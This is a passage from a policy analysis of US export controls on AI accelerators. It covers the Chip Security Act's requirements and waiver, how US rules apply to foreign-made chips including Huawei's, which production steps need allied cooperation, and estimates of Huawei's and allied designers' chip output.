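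Companies in Taiwan and South Korea already vet customers under American rules, without a matching law at home. This is good but limited evidence that US law can substitute for allied law, because a foundry can vet customers and count transistors in its own offices. The foundry rule does not trace chips after they leave the factory.

### Who designs a chip when several companies work on it

The Act exempts a company that only fabricates chips but covers one that "also designs" them. It doesn't define designing, which can be unclear when companies split the work. For Google's TPU, Google specifies the chip, Broadcom does the physical design, and MediaTek of Taiwan does similar work for some newer versions.

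It hardly matters for the exemption which of the three is the designer, because only a fabricator can use the exemption and none of them makes the chip. A company like Samsung is harder to classify because it runs a foundry, designs its own chips and helps foundry customers with their designs. If Samsung's engineers produce the final layout for a start-up's chip and Samsung then manufactures it, Samsung has arguably also designed it. Commerce would have to decide how much design help makes a foundry the designer.

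The designer's identity matters more under the foundry rule. If an unknown firm in Singapore orders a chip and MediaTek lays it out, the designer could be either the Singaporean firm or MediaTek, which is Taiwanese, and the foundry's options may depend on which one counts. If the layout company counted, a shell company could have its chip treated as a reputable firm's design by hiring that firm to lay it out.

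For a chip security mandate, the most useful test is probably which company controls the firmware and holds the keys used to approve its updates. That company can add a location check and keep it working. For the TPU, it would presumably be Google, whether Broadcom or MediaTek did the layout.

### A Huawei chip made in China

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are subject to US rules for the same reason as the Korean chip. Huawei's main foundry, SMIC in Shanghai, uses American equipment, and the better Ascend chips exceed the 3A090 thresholds. Huawei has also been on the Entity List since 2019, which means many transactions with it separately require a licence.

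In May 2025 Commerce used this reasoning to warn the rest of the world against using Ascend chips, in the same package as its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Commerce first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The guidance itself is worded more carefully and relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, use, service or finance an item when they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

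Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* says that BIS advises anyone dealing in chips like Huawei's to check whether the designer was authorized to send its production technology to the foundry and whether the foundry could legally send the finished chip back. A buyer who followed this advice would have to ask Huawei for US licences that probably don't exist, so the advice amounts to a warning to avoid these chips.

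The warning can deter buyers outside China. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, or to borrow from an American bank, has a strong reason not to install Huawei's. But most Ascend chips stay in China, where the warning can have very little effect. US officials can't inspect an Ascend cluster in Shenzhen, and Huawei won't add an American location check to its firmware. The legal claim would also weaken if SMIC could one day make these chips without American tools or software.

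Huawei's chips hardly matter for diversion, but they are a large problem for a treaty that limits AI training, and extending US jurisdiction cannot solve it.

| | Nvidia chip, Taiwan to Malaysia | Korean or Japanese chip made at TSMC or Samsung | Huawei chip made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do US rules apply? | Yes | Yes, if it meets the 3A090 thresholds | Yes, on paper |
| Main rule | Foreign direct product rule, plus the November licence requirement | Foreign direct product rule, plus the foundry rule | Foreign direct product rule, Entity List and General Prohibition 10 |
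| Who could enforce them? | The bureau against Nvidia; Malaysian authorities against local resellers | The bureau through foundries and software suppliers; otherwise the designer's own government | Nobody from outside in China; the bureau against some buyers elsewhere |

### What the Chip Security Act requires and exempts

The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have authorized Commerce to issue a foreign direct product rule specifically for the chips the Act covers. The June 2026 text doesn't mention such a rule.

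| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the mechanism | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Foreign-designed chips | Commerce may issue a foreign direct product rule | Commerce relies on its existing export-control powers |
| Hardware | No duty to require hardware-based location checks | No duty to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware |
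| Records | From holders of export licences or other authorizations | From anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |
| Chips in the United States | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The worldwide rule for 3A090 chips already exists, so dropping the named rule matters less than it might seem. But under the earlier wording, Congress would have explicitly allowed Commerce to use such a rule for this purpose. The June text would offer less support for the mandate if a foreign designer challenged it or a later administration narrowed the existing rule.

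Commerce must require that any covered chip going to or within a foreign country "be secured". This central requirement doesn't specify who must secure the chip, and Commerce must ask for public comment on which categories of people it binds. TSMC is exempt from the security requirement when it only fabricates chips, but Commerce can still demand its records. The Congressional Budget Office noted that companies that need no licence must also provide records, and it expects them to have the information readily available. That is plausible for a foundry's shipping lists, but doubtful for a company that is the third to resell a used server.

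The hardware clause would stop Commerce from using the Act to require a new circuit for location checks, but the newer wording would allow a check that uses a device key already in the chip. The clause applies only to location checks. After an assessment due within two years of enactment, Commerce could require other improvements, such as better protection against tampering, within a further two years. If the Act became law this month, those improvements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

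The exemptions are all written as "rules of construction", under which nothing in the Act may "be construed to direct" Commerce to do the listed things. A court might read that as a prohibition, or it might conclude that Congress merely declined to order these steps. Another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. But export law gives no obvious way to regulate a chip that stays in the United States with an American owner, so the exemption for those chips probably holds.

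The waiver is the clause most likely to matter later. Commerce must compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It may waive any requirement of the Act, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, if it determines that:

- the security mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness
- they are inconsistent with national security
- its other export-control powers have failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act's requirements.

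All of these conditions must be met, and Commerce must send Congress a quantitative analysis. But the Act doesn't say what volume is sufficient, and it gives Congress no special power to stop the waiver. If foreign chips without a mechanism became common, Nvidia could argue that its own chips should no longer have to carry one. Allied laws would weaken that argument by reducing the number of Korean and Japanese chips without a compatible mechanism, but they wouldn't help if the competing chips came from Huawei.

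The final defence bill may change any of these clauses.

### Whether US jurisdiction can replace allied law

The strongest evidence for relying on US law is how foreign companies have behaved under it. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, within months of a new foreign direct product rule, although Taiwan had passed no equivalent law. Washington can also put pressure on governments. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This pressure may get results faster than years of negotiation over a common standard.

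US law works on companies and governments that can be found and have something to lose, but smuggling cases usually involve people who try to avoid being found. Suppose that 400 accelerators in a Malaysian data centre stop responding. Someone has to enter the building, which US agents have no right to do without permission. Someone then has to get the reseller's invoices, and if the reseller refuses to hand them over, only a Malaysian court can readily compel it to. If the invoices are forged, prosecuting the forgers requires a local case or an extradition.

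The paperwork has the same weakness. US regulations include a model certificate, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that foreign suppliers can use to tell customers that an item falls under US rules. The signer vouches for this only to the best of their "knowledge", so if one company near the start of the supply chain lies, later signers can be honest and still be wrong.

Local law can also obstruct US requirements. The Act requires Commerce to determine how its rules would apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, and to be flexible where those countries' laws require it. A country could forbid its data centres from sending usage or inventory records to a US agency. An agreement would settle in advance whether they could send them. It could also settle what allies get in return. The Act places its records under the confidentiality rule for export licensing, so an allied government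 might not see them unless Commerce chose to share them.

US enforcement has been uneven even where it doesn't depend on other governments. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that advanced chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences before then, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap. Matching laws abroad might have stopped some of those sales while US officials disagreed about their own rules.

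US jurisdiction is probably enough to get a security function into chips, because the relevant companies are American or depend on American suppliers. But it is a poor substitute for allied help in finding out what happened to a chip that has stopped responding.

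## Finding the production steps that need allied help

Some chip security features depend only on the designer, while others depend on every factory that handles the chip. Nvidia can send a software location check to a data centre in Norway as an update, but a factory has to fit a tamper-resistant casing while it packages the chip, most likely in Taiwan. A complete count of the world's accelerators would need figures from factories about all their customers, including some with no connection to Nvidia.

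| Feature | What it relies on | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software or firmware | The designer's code and a device key already in the chip | The designer |
| Protected keys, locked test ports, tamper-resistant casing | A chip built exactly as designed, and careful handling of keys | The designer, plus its foundry, packager and test companies |
| Complete count of accelerators | Output and sales records for dies, memory and packages | TSMC, the three memory makers, and other packagers and test companies |

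### Whether a software check is feasible

A software check needs little from the factory. TSMC didn't have to change anything for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which uses an agent, a small program that runs on the customer's server. Converge Digest describes the agent as open source and read-only, so it collects data without changing the machine's settings. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 of its data-centre processors. That is less than 2% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold by October 2025, though the new requirement for foreign neoclouds should raise the share. Bloomberg's reporters called the wider programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

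The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) sets out the industry's public position, which has been much more doubtful. In a letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to let government standards experts and the industry evaluate the technology together before writing any requirement into law.

In Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's private reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and said governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion".

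The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to on-chip mechanisms, which suggests it had new hardware in mind, while a ping can work with software and a key that the chip already has. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people familiar with the operation, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Google's case is an easy one, because it owns the buildings and has no reason to falsify the locations. Still, the evidence favours Foster on the narrow question of whether software can report a cooperative customer's location.

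The trade associations have a better argument about scale. They want the technology validated across a global deployment first, which nobody has done. But as the CAIS Action Fund points out, they also oppose the deployment that would test it. Commerce could address this by starting with a few large customers. A 2025 draft of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee, limited the initial requirement to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so it wouldn't have forced companies to invent anything.

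Nvidia's deeper worry may be losing foreign customers' trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as one problem because both could make those customers suspicious of its chips. A ping needs neither a backdoor nor a remote off switch, but a bank in Tokyo may not believe the US government when it says so. The bank might object less if the Japanese government had examined the code and endorsed the check. Allied agreement could therefore help even with a feature that the chip designer can build alone.

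### What hardware adds

A software check is only as secure as the device key it relies on, so the chip has to protect that key even from the chip's owner.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed the available defences in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A security module is a small processor on the chip that checks whether the firmware is genuine. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. A tamper-resistant enclosure is a housing that makes the chip hard to open, or destroys it if someone tries. CNAS found that Nvidia's H100 already had versions of the first two, but that they probably couldn't withstand an attacker with physical access. A smuggler has physical access and can spend months on the attack.

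Newer chips may be better protected than the ones CNAS examined, but improvements still have to come from circuits and casings, so they depend on companies in Taiwan and elsewhere building what the designer asked for. CNAS also recommended common standards for hardware security, starting from an existing US government standard that defines four levels of protection for secure processors. With a common standard, an allied foundry or test company could follow one set of requirements for every designer.

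### From wafer to server

Isaacs (2025) testified to the Senate for the Semiconductor Industry Association that turning raw silicon into a packaged chip takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps. A security official can group the ones that matter into five stages.

| Stage | Main companies and places | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, with some output in Arizona; Samsung in South Korea | Number of wafers made for each customer and design |
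| Wafer test | TSMC, ASE and King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) in Taiwan | Which dies on each wafer work, and any identity numbers written into them |
| Packaging with HBM | TSMC in Taiwan, with some work by ASE and Amkor | Which dies and memory stacks went into which chip |
| Final test | KYEC and ASE in Taiwan | Serial number, test results and public key of each finished chip |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Super Micro in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | Which chips are in which server, and where the server went |

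In fabrication, the foundry prints each layer of the circuit through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Someone who altered a mask could weaken a security circuit while leaving the rest of the chip working normally. The designer could check for this by grinding down a few finished chips, photographing each layer and comparing the images with the original layout. But this destroys the chips, so the designer can't check every one. In practice, designers trust TSMC, which would lose its business if customers caught it changing their designs.

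The wafer count also limits the number of chips. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 63 H100-sized dies, so 10,000 wafers can produce at most about 630,000. Defects reduce that number, and an auditor would need the foundry's yield figures to know by how much.

During wafer test, a machine touches fine needles to each die to see whether it works. The machine can also write an identity number into the die by blowing fuses, tiny links that can change only once. This number is much more useful than a label because it can't be moved to another chip. Smugglers have been accused of using a hair dryer to move labels between servers.

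The HBM stacks that arrive for packaging have serial numbers too, because the industry standard for HBM provides for an electronically readable record of the serial number, maker and week of manufacture. The packager can therefore record which stacks went into which accelerator. Packaging is also the natural stage for fitting a tamper-resistant casing. CNAS suggested that the US government's research programme on advanced packaging could develop one, but it would protect many chips only if TSMC used it on its own production lines.

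In final test, a company such as KYEC runs the finished chip at high temperatures and speeds and rejects the failures. It should also close the debug ports, which engineers use to look inside a chip while developing it. If the ports stay open, an attacker may be able to read secrets from the chip, and the open ports can't be seen from outside.

The server maker is the first company in this sequence to learn where the chips are going. Its records are more useful for catching diversion than all the earlier ones, because a smuggled Nvidia chip usually has a normal history until someone sells the server. They are also less sensitive than a foundry's yield figures. An export officer who could ask allied governments for only one kind of record should ask for the server maker's.

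### Who puts the key in

A modern device key has two halves. The chip keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public half can check the signatures. The designer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip.

A factory can install the key in two ways. With injection, a locked computer on the test line creates the private key and sends it to the chip, which stores it in fuses. Anyone who copies the keys during this transfer can later impersonate every chip in the batch. With on-chip generation, the chip creates its own private key from random electrical noise and reveals only the matching public key, so the factory has no private key that someone could steal.

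A corrupt employee at the test company could still register the public key of an ordinary computer under the serial number of a real accelerator. The accelerator could then go to China while the computer answered its pings from Tokyo. The designer's best defence is to compare records from different companies. This would expose a test company that requested 10,050 certificates for a batch in which the packager assembled only 10,000 chips. But substituting one key for another would leave the totals equal, so the designer would also need to check samples of finished chips against their certificates.

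All of this needs help from factories in allied countries, but not necessarily from their governments. Under ordinary contracts, Nvidia can own the computers that install keys, choose on-chip key generation and send auditors to KYEC. Governments can add criminal penalties, and Taiwan already has some. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three people accused of stealing secrets about TSMC's most advanced process. A new international agreement on device keys therefore seems less urgent than one on sales records.

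### How few companies make the parts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) measures how much of the world's supply of three parts goes into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It uses Epoch's estimates of each company's chip sales to work out how many of each part the chips required, allows for defects and stock, and compares the result with total production of that part.

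TSMC has the vast majority of the capacity for the most advanced processor wafers and essentially all the CoWoS capacity. The four US designers used almost all of the CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and roughly 80–85% by late 2025, after TSMC expanded its capacity. They also used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. But they took about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers over the two years, because the same factories also make chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment.

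Memory is also the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, when packaging was 15% and the processor dies 13%. The 63% could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all skew it the same way, but memory is the largest cost even at 54%.

Inspectors could detect undeclared AI processors more easily by tracking HBM and CoWoS than by tracking wafers. An undeclared batch would be hard to notice among the wafers, since about nine in ten are used for something else. HBM and CoWoS have few other uses, so a missing batch of either would stand out much more. HBM looks slightly better for this purpose because three companies make all of it, and they already know how many stacks they shipped.

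US officials already have a reason to want these figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the licensing policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China requires applicants to show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers. Nobody can show that without knowing how much memory and packaging there is.

### Counting chips by their memory

Memory records make it possible to check a designer's declarations against figures from a different company:

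expected chips = (stacks delivered − stacks still in stock − stacks scrapped) ÷ stacks per chip

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory in 36 GB stacks, so each chip needs eight stacks. Suppose that in one year the three memory makers deliver 8.4 million of these stacks for B300s. By the end of the year, the packagers have scrapped 160,000 and still have 240,000 in storage. That leaves 8 million stacks, enough for 1 million chips. If the designer has declared only 950,000 chips, the other 50,000 are unaccounted for.

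Counting processor dies provides a second check. Each B300 contains two, so a million chips should have used 2 million good dies. A company that wanted to hide 50,000 chips would have to get both a memory maker and a foundry to falsify their records, or find outside sources for both parts.

The method is much better at finding large gaps than small ones. If the figure for delivered stacks is wrong by 5%, the result is wrong by about 50,000 chips, as many as were missing in the example. Epoch AI has this problem because it uses public data. It warns that its quarterly figures are less certain than its annual ones because nobody outside the companies knows exactly when they used the parts. The companies' own records should be much more accurate, but they would have to break down deliveries by product. A chip with 144 GB needs only four of the same stacks, so dividing all deliveries by eight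 would miss half of those chips.

Memory records help find chips that nobody declared, which matters to treaty inspectors and to anyone estimating what Huawei can build. They do little to help an export officer find a smuggled B300, because Nvidia declared that chip correctly when it was made.

### Samsung's sales to China in December 2024

Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* describes the export controls on HBM that the US Commerce Department announced on 2 December 2024. They took effect about a month later. In that month, Samsung alone shipped roughly 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, The Decoder reports, citing SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI gives the same estimate and values the stacks at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each.

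Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for

7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000 chips.

That is more than SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. A separate SemiAnalysis estimate confirms that eight stacks per chip is the right number to divide by. It put China's entire stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or 8.1 stacks each.

The shipments also left a trace in data that doesn't track Chinese sales. When Epoch AI subtracted what the four US designers used from the world's HBM supply, the remainder jumped to about 38% of the total in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says this fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling, though the remainder also includes unused stock and errors. An analyst using only public data could see that something large had happened, but an official with Samsung's sales ledger could have seen the amounts and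 the buyers while the shipments were still going on.

The 875,000 figure is an upper limit on the extra chips Huawei could make, and the true number is probably lower. Other Chinese companies may have bought some of the memory stacks, some may have gone into older chips that need fewer, and some would have failed during packaging. Huawei would also need processor dies to use the memory for AI.

SemiAnalysis reported that HBM kept reaching China after the controls began, packaged with other chips, because the ban covered loose stacks but allowed many finished products that contained them. A count that ended with the first buyer would have recorded this memory as properly used. Memory records therefore need to follow each stack into a product that someone has checked.

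The December sales seem to have been legal, so better records alone wouldn't have stopped them. South Korea could have held the shipments back for a month if it had agreed to the controls beforehand. Washington could also have made the rule effective immediately, since its foreign direct product rule already covered Samsung. The episode is strong evidence for coordinating start dates with allies and weaker evidence for writing matching laws.

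### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

Huawei used more deception to get its processor dies. TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020, but in 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found a TSMC die inside. Analysts estimate that Huawei stockpiled nearly 3 million dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered them from TSMC, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. 3DTested reports that SemiAnalysis and Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing power, both estimated about 3 million. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number at more than 2 million.

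A 910C has two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for about 1.5 million chips, close to the 1.6 million that SemiAnalysis calculated from the memory. This suggests that Huawei was collecting both parts in matching quantities, though it isn't proof, because SemiAnalysis produced both the memory figure and one of the die estimates. TSMC and Samsung each saw orders for only one of the parts, and neither had any reason to share that information with the other.

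An allied check could have flagged Sophgo's order when it was placed. TSMC could have compared the design with Huawei's first Ascend 910, which it had made before 2020. Officials could also have asked why a fairly small designer needed tens of thousands of wafers of large AI dies, and who its customers were. The US foundry rule now requires foundries to do much of this checking.

The next opportunity came after delivery. Dies like these have to go into packages with HBM and then into servers, so someone could have asked Sophgo to show the finished products. Inspectors from Taiwan or the United States couldn't have entered Sophgo's warehouse in China, but TSMC could have withheld the next batch until Sophgo gave a convincing answer. If Taiwan and South Korea had been sharing records, officials might also have noticed that millions of dies and millions of memory stacks were going to Chinese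 buyers while very few declared accelerators were coming out.

Shared records would have been less useful against a careful front company with real products. CSIS warned in a report, cited by TrendForce, that approved companies might be tempted to place orders for Huawei at TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Intel is American, so this weakness isn't confined to allied countries. It was also unclear how Huawei got the memory for its 910C chip. Samsung and SK Hynix told reporters that they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, yet TechInsights found older HBM from both companies in the 910C. CSIS thought that Huawei might have used shell companies.

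A location mandate on American chips would have done nothing in either case. The dies and the memory were not a US designer's products, so Nvidia and AMD could not have built a location check into them. Taiwan's government later closed part of the gap by adding Huawei to its export-control list in June 2025, without waiting for a wider agreement.

### Whether contracts, Micron and US factories are enough

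For Nvidia's own chips, agreement between governments is largely unnecessary, because Nvidia can demand good records and careful key handling from its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was using more than three-quarters of the world's HBM by the end of 2025, and no supplier wants to lose a customer that large. Nvidia's contracts can require TSMC to account for every die and KYEC for every key. Google and Amazon can do the same, though their requirements would also have to cover partners such as Broadcom, Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip, which Epoch AI lists as helping to develop their chips.

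But a designer's contracts cover only its own orders, and the parts that reached Huawei came from other customers' orders. Nvidia had no right to see what Sophgo was buying from TSMC or which Chinese companies were buying memory from Samsung. Such a right would be strange, because it would also let Nvidia see AMD's orders. Only a government, or a neutral body that all the companies trust, could collect everyone's records and compare them.

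The memory makers also have bargaining power over Nvidia. Epoch AI reported in May that all three had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A buyer facing that shortage can ask for serial numbers, but it may not want to risk its place in the queue by pressing its supplier on how it treats other customers.

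Washington could try to demand the records itself. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world for data on their orders and inventories. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld information about individual customers. That request was voluntary, and the Chip Security Act would give Commerce stronger powers over records of exported accelerators, and perhaps of loose memory stacks. But South Korea would probably object if Samsung had to send its customer list to a foreign government with no say over who saw it next.

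Micron is easier for US officials to deal with because it is an American company and has to answer to them wherever its factories are. However, it had only about a fifth of the HBM market in 2025, so its records would help in checking its own sales but would leave out roughly four in every five HBM stacks. Buyers also can't switch to Micron while it has no memory to spare.

New factories in the United States will bring some of the work within reach of American inspectors. TSMC already makes advanced wafers in Arizona. In October 2025, it and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to open a large plant in Arizona in early 2028, and SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in Indiana the same year. Micron expected its new Idaho factory to start producing memory wafers in 2027.

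If these plants open on schedule, a US designer could eventually have some accelerators made, packaged and tested entirely in the United States. That would be especially useful for keys and tamper-resistant casings, which are safest when the designer can visit the production line often. It would help much less with the count, because another company like Sophgo would probably place its orders in Taiwan or South Korea, where most of the capacity will still be, and a factory in Arizona would have no record of those orders.

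## Estimating how long the US design lead will last

The case for the US acting alone gets weaker if buyers can choose good accelerators designed by foreign companies. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, already produce accelerators in volume, but mostly in Chinese factories and almost entirely for Chinese customers. Designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe sell very few so far, and they depend on the same foundries and memory makers as Nvidia.

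### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share would reach only 6%.

To get the figure of 1.5 million, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support.

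| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese-made HBM, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. Even the 240,000 figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei is shipping memory under its own name without saying who manufactures it.

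Prices also point to a shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much, so a buyer who can get either chip has little financial reason to choose Huawei's, at least for work that depends on raw arithmetic.

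For now, fabrication is a smaller problem for Huawei than memory. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough advanced capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei could make millions of dies a month from 20,000 wafers. But Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor made at SMIC takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three at TSMC for similar processes. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does. That is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² for the Ascend 950, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

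The other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same factories. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales, according to Epoch AI. If all were its current model, they would equal about 130,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to make them, and Cambricon would still need HBM.

### What Huawei plans to sell by 2030

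Huawei has sped up its plans and will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, though Huawei admits it can't meet demand. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028, and each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last.

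Even on that schedule, the 970 would only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC, and Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip.

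Some analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the 950DT does half the arithmetic of an H100, unless the analysts were comparing memory. The 950DT can move data to and from memory about as fast as an H100, which often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model. Training a model on Ascend chips is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried it with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

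Epoch AI also calculated how far Huawei would trail if it had only Chinese-made HBM:

gap in computing output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per GB of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output of computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11, because CXMT plans to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month to 100,000, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its chips improve. Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

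These forecasts could be wrong about CXMT, whose progress outsiders can't easily observe. Huawei is also better at building large systems than chips. It plans to link 8,192 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia links 72, and good software could make Huawei's weak chips more useful than their specifications suggest. But Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge how well this works.

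### Exports of Chinese chips

Chinese chips matter to an official trying to stop diversion mainly if other countries buy them. Huawei keeps its Ascend chips mainly for the Chinese market and plans hardly any exports, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), a Hungarian news item on the company's autumn conference. But the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. These accounts can both be true if Huawei exports few chips and chooses those exports for political effect.

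The known deals fit that description. Huawei bid to send 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt, and the State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Malaysia has been considering the Ascend 910C for a $494 million national AI project, but the number of chips is unclear and it hadn't announced a supplier at the time of the report (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000. Together with the chips offered to Egypt, that would be around 20,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.1% of the world's AI chip sales this year.

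Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government wants the project to give it more control over national data. A buyer with that aim might well dislike American chips that report their location. But Huawei chips would replace that foreign risk with another, dependence on a Chinese supplier.

### Designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe

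The allied designers are much smaller.

| Designer | Main chips | Who makes them | Money raised or granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, South Korea | RNGD | TSMC, with SK Hynix HBM | $125 million in July 2025 |
| Rebellions, South Korea | ATOM and Rebel-Quad | Samsung, with Samsung HBM in Rebel-Quad | $250 million in September 2025, $400 million in March 2026 |
| Preferred Networks, Japan | MN-Core | TSMC, with Samsung chosen for a later chip | ¥19 billion (about $125 million) in December 2024 |
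| Graphcore, Britain | IPU | TSMC, without HBM | About $700 million before SoftBank bought it in 2024 |
| VSORA, France | Jotunn8 | TSMC, with HBM | $46 million in April 2025 |

FuriosaAI is a useful test because some of its production figures are public. It turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025, received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD cards in January 2026, and reportedly planned about 20,000 for the year. An RNGD performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a quarter as many as an H100, so 20,000 of them would equal roughly 5,000 H100s. The chip's total processing performance of about 4,100 and performance density of about 6 put it in category 3A090, so the US foreign direct product rule applies to it even though FuriosaAI is small.

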